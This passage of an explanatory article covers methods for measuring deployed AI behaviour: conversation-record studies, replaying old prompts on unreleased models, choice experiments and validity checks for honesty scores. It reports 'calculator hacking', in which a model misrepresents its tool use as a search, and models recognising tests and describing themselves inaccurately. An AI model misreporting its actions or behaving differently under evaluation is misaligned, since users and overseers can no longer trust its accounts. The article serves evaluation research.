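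Those answers depend heavily on how researchers word the questions. Anthropic withheld one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. It warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. For example, a study that asked "How did the assistant mislead the user?" without allowing the answer "It didn't" would find deception in every conversation. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing.

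Consent also affects who is in the sample. The pilot left out business and API customers, and its Claude Code sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. For ordinary Claude conversations, Anthropic relies on its privacy policy instead of a separate choice by the user, which gives a broader sample but weaker consent.

Privacy researchers at Imperial College London couldn't identify anyone from the pilot's data. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system, so its protections don't formally guarantee privacy.

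Even a complete record of a conversation leaves out what happens afterward. If Claude helps someone write a contract, the record won't include a court case over it two years later. Tamkin and colleagues add that their system can miss rare behavior and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

### Replaying old prompts on a new model

Each model's record also reflects its own customers, so a model that attracts hackers will look worse than one that attracts poets. Replay avoids this problem by giving a new model the prompts that people sent to an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series:

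1. Choose random points in recent conversations, keep everything up to the user's latest message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the grader's instructions and measure how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

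The last step can show that the forecast was wrong. The table compares replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, and with assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

| Forecast | Result for replay | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Will a kind of prohibited content become more or less common? | 92% correct | Difficult prompts: 54% correct |
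| The same question for all kinds of misbehavior | 84% correct | – |
| How common will each kind of prohibited content be with GPT-5.4? | Closer for 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: closer for 3 |
| How common will each of 20 kinds of misbehavior be with GPT-5.4? | Closer for 11 | No change: closer for 9 |

The first two rows cover only misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay was clearly better than the difficult prompts at predicting the direction of those changes. But on the score that the researchers chose in advance, it was no better overall than assuming no change. Its predictions were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior that did change by that much. Tossing a coin for each kind would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

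The worst forecast involved a form of dishonesty called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Users have no reason to complain about this if they get the right sum. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They also found in hindsight that replay would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

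For this kind of misbehavior, the grader reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which can help it distinguish a lie from a mistake. The method will work less well if future models reason less openly.

Replay has the same consent problem as other records. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it train on their data, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Replay can also easily miss rare failures, since a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. If a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

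Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents change files and send messages, and an unreleased model shouldn't do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. An AI judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones and picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

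Outsiders can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. That is a modest result, but anyone with access to the models could use the same prompts to compare models from several companies.

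Real prompts have another advantage, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines the same problem in agents, using real Claude Code sessions from inside the UK's AI Security Institute.

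### Experiments on choice

Records and replay measure behavior directly, but they don't show whether people choose a model because of that behavior. Experiments can help by changing one influence on choice at a time.

Randomly assigned defaults can separate preference from habit. Suppose a coding service starts half its new customers on model A and half on model B, and lets everyone switch with one click. A month later, 80% of the first group use A, compared with 40% of the second. If nobody avoids a model just because it is the default, then 40% of customers want A whichever model they start on, 20% want B whichever they start on, and 40% keep the default. Customers with a firm preference favor A by two to one. If A had been everyone's default, it would have led in usage by four to one.

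The same experiment can measure reliability. Suppose auditors find errors in 4.0% of tasks in the group that started with A and 4.4% in the group that started with B. The groups differ by 40 percentage points in their use of A. Among customers who follow the default, A therefore reduces the error rate by about 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 percentage point. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It assumes that the default affects errors only through the model people use. Auditors would need to check about 40,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point difference between the groups.

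Some existing studies come close to this design. Agent Arena, OpenAI's A/B tests and METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 all assigned models at random, but didn't then observe which model people would choose for themselves. METR's part of the Anthropic pilot used Claude Code sessions from before and after a new Claude release. Early results suggest that newer models save people more time. But the sessions weren't randomly assigned to models, so the later ones may involve different users or tasks. The estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI also came from Claude, although they correlated with known times from an earlier study.

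A different experiment can show whether people choose an unreliable model because they can't see its errors. Researchers let people choose between models, show them independently verified error rates and let them choose again. Suppose model A makes more errors than model B, but its errors are harder to notice. If the share of participants choosing A falls from 60% to 35% after they see the figures, at least a quarter of them switched. Some people would switch anyway, so a control group should choose twice without seeing the figures. If A's share doesn't change, people may not care about the errors, may not believe the figures or may have already known about them.

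Los Angeles County tried something similar in 1998, when it introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers' choices became more sensitive to hygiene. Their study wasn't a randomized trial, and the finding may not carry over to chatbots, but it suggests that buyers can respond to a hidden quality once someone trustworthy measures it.

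Another weakness is that people usually judge an answer before they know how it worked out. Delayed ratings address this. Suppose 90% of users approve of A's advice on the day they receive it and 80% approve of B's. Three months later, when they know the results, 65% still approve of A's advice and 75% of B's, which reverses the order. Researchers should choose in advance whom to ask and include people who have stopped using the model, because otherwise its least satisfied users will be missing.

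Waiting to ask for a new rating doesn't help with users who never learn the outcome, such as the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. An expert would have to check the advice and tell them the result before they rate it again.

### Combining what people say with what they do

Surveys can ask about models that don't exist yet, but people don't have to pay for their answers. Usage data record real choices, but in the market, price, quality and brand tend to change together. Around 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to combine stated and revealed preferences. It extends the logit model by assuming that people have the same tastes in both settings, while the two kinds of data contain different amounts of noise:

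real choices: V = a·quality − b·price + market effects

survey answers: V = s × (a·quality − b·price + survey effects)

The taste weights a and b are the same in both equations. Market effects include habit and defaults, while survey effects include the wish to sound responsible. The scale s adjusts for noise, which in a logit model shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so s = 0.5 means the random part of survey answers has twice the standard deviation of the random part of real choices.

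The table compares estimates from real choices with estimates from two surveys, using invented numbers. The quality weight divided by the price weight is how much people would pay for one more point of quality.

| Source | Weight on quality | Weight on price | Value of one quality point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 0.10 | 0.20 | $0.50 |
| Survey 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | $0.50 |
| Survey 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | $2.50 |

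Halving both of the real weights gives Survey 1's weights, so its respondents could have the same tastes and just give noisier answers. No single scaling factor turns the real weights into those of Survey 2, whose respondents seem to care much less about price when they aren't paying. The Swait-Louviere test checks for such conflicts, and SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo* advises against combining the data if the test finds one.

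In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada used joint estimation to predict how service changes would affect intercity travel, and their model accurately reproduced the observed totals. A similar study of AI could ask people to choose between a cheap model with a verified error rate of 1% and an expensive one with a rate of 3%, a combination that may be rare in the market. Real usage data would then keep the estimates in line with what people actually pay for.

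*Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) extends this approach by also using people's ratings of a service as clues to qualities that nobody has measured directly. For AI models, perceived trustworthiness could be one such quality.

Surveys often ask each person to make several choices, and those answers aren't independent. *Combining RP and SP data* criticizes a popular method of joint estimation for treating them as if they were. For questions about alignment, though, the main limit is that joint estimation measures people's tastes, not the model's behavior. If people can't tell when a model is lying, neither their usage nor their survey answers will reveal it, and combining the two will only give a more precise estimate of what people want.

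### Do different measures of honesty agree?

A score called "honesty" may measure something else, such as charm. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, checked for this by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

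One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, but 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of courtesy. The children may have judged whether they liked someone and then given similar marks for everything.

Users could rate AI models in the same way. The invented correlations below compare tests of honesty and capability with users' ratings of the same two traits.

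| | Honesty test | Capability test | Users' honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 0.30 | | |
| Users' honesty rating | 0.20 | 0.55 | |
| Users' capability rating | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Users' honesty ratings correlate at only 0.20 with the honesty test, but at 0.55 with the capability test and 0.85 with users' capability ratings. The honesty ratings are therefore mostly a second measure of how capable the models seem. For them to count as evidence of honesty, their correlation with the honesty test would have to be higher than the other two.

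The tests might fail this check too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability generally ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept. The accuracy score from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. A model that answers "the man" may be biased, or may have missed that the text doesn't say.

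Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad, because a concept like safety has several parts. Honesty does too, so researchers should check each part separately. Asking the models about themselves can't replace these checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves differed from their behavior.

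Usage share doesn't fit easily into such a table, because each model has only one share, which can't provide separate scores for honesty and capability. A more specific measure could separate the two, such as how many customers leave after an audit shows them a false statement. Even then, with 25 models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.40 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

### How much should a gain in share change someone's mind?

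Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change a probability. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, then sees it gain market share. Suppose also that an honest model would gain share with a probability of 0.45 and a dishonest one with a probability of 0.55, perhaps because flattery attracts customers. The new probability that the model is honest is:

(0.45 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5) = 0.45

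The gain lowers the probability of honesty from 50% to 45%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real market. Different assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumed market | Chance that an honest model gains share | Chance that a dishonest model gains share | Probability of honesty after a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery attracts customers | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Honesty makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
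| Customers check the answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |

Someone who doesn't know whether honesty helps or hurts sales should hardly change their mind. For example, if the chances are equally likely to be 0.45 and 0.55 or 0.55 and 0.45, they average 0.50 for both kinds of model, and the probability stays at 50%.

Repeated gains count as separate evidence only if they are independent. In the first market, five independent gains in a row would lower the probability that the model is honest to 27%. But if one large customer caused all five by gradually moving its work to the model, they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

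Researchers would need to test the honesty of many models, without using market data, to replace the example's invented inputs with real ones. Suppose 18 of 40 honest models and 22 of 40 dishonest ones gained market share. Those results match the 0.45 and 0.55 in the example, but a difference that small could easily be luck. Researchers would need about 390 models of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Experiments in which people see verified error rates are more practical, because they can collect thousands of choices between just two models.

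### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People use A more than B. | Usage shares with a date, a unit and a list of whose use is missing |
| People prefer A to B at current prices. | Choices by people who can switch easily, with the default assigned at random |
| People like A for more than its name. | Choices between the same models with the names hidden |
| Buyers care about reliability. | Choices before and after people see verified error rates, with a control group |
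| A is more reliable than B for a certain kind of work. | Both models' results on the same random sample of that work, with checks that catch errors users miss |
| A gives good advice. | Ratings or expert checks after the outcome is known, including people who stopped using A |
| A rarely deceives people in real use. | A random sample of conversations, the grader's error rates and a list of excluded customers |
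| A never deceives people. | No sample can prove this; one with no cases in n conversations only limits the rate to about 3/n |
| The next version of A will behave better. | A replay forecast from before the release, compared with real rates afterwards |
| A is honest. | Comparisons of what A says with what it represents as true, using several methods that agree with each other more than with measures of capability or charm |
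| A is aligned. | Separate evidence for each part of alignment, including behavior when nobody is checking and effects on people who didn't choose the model |
| A's growing share is a sign that it is aligned. | Evidence that aligned models gain share more often than misaligned ones in the same market |
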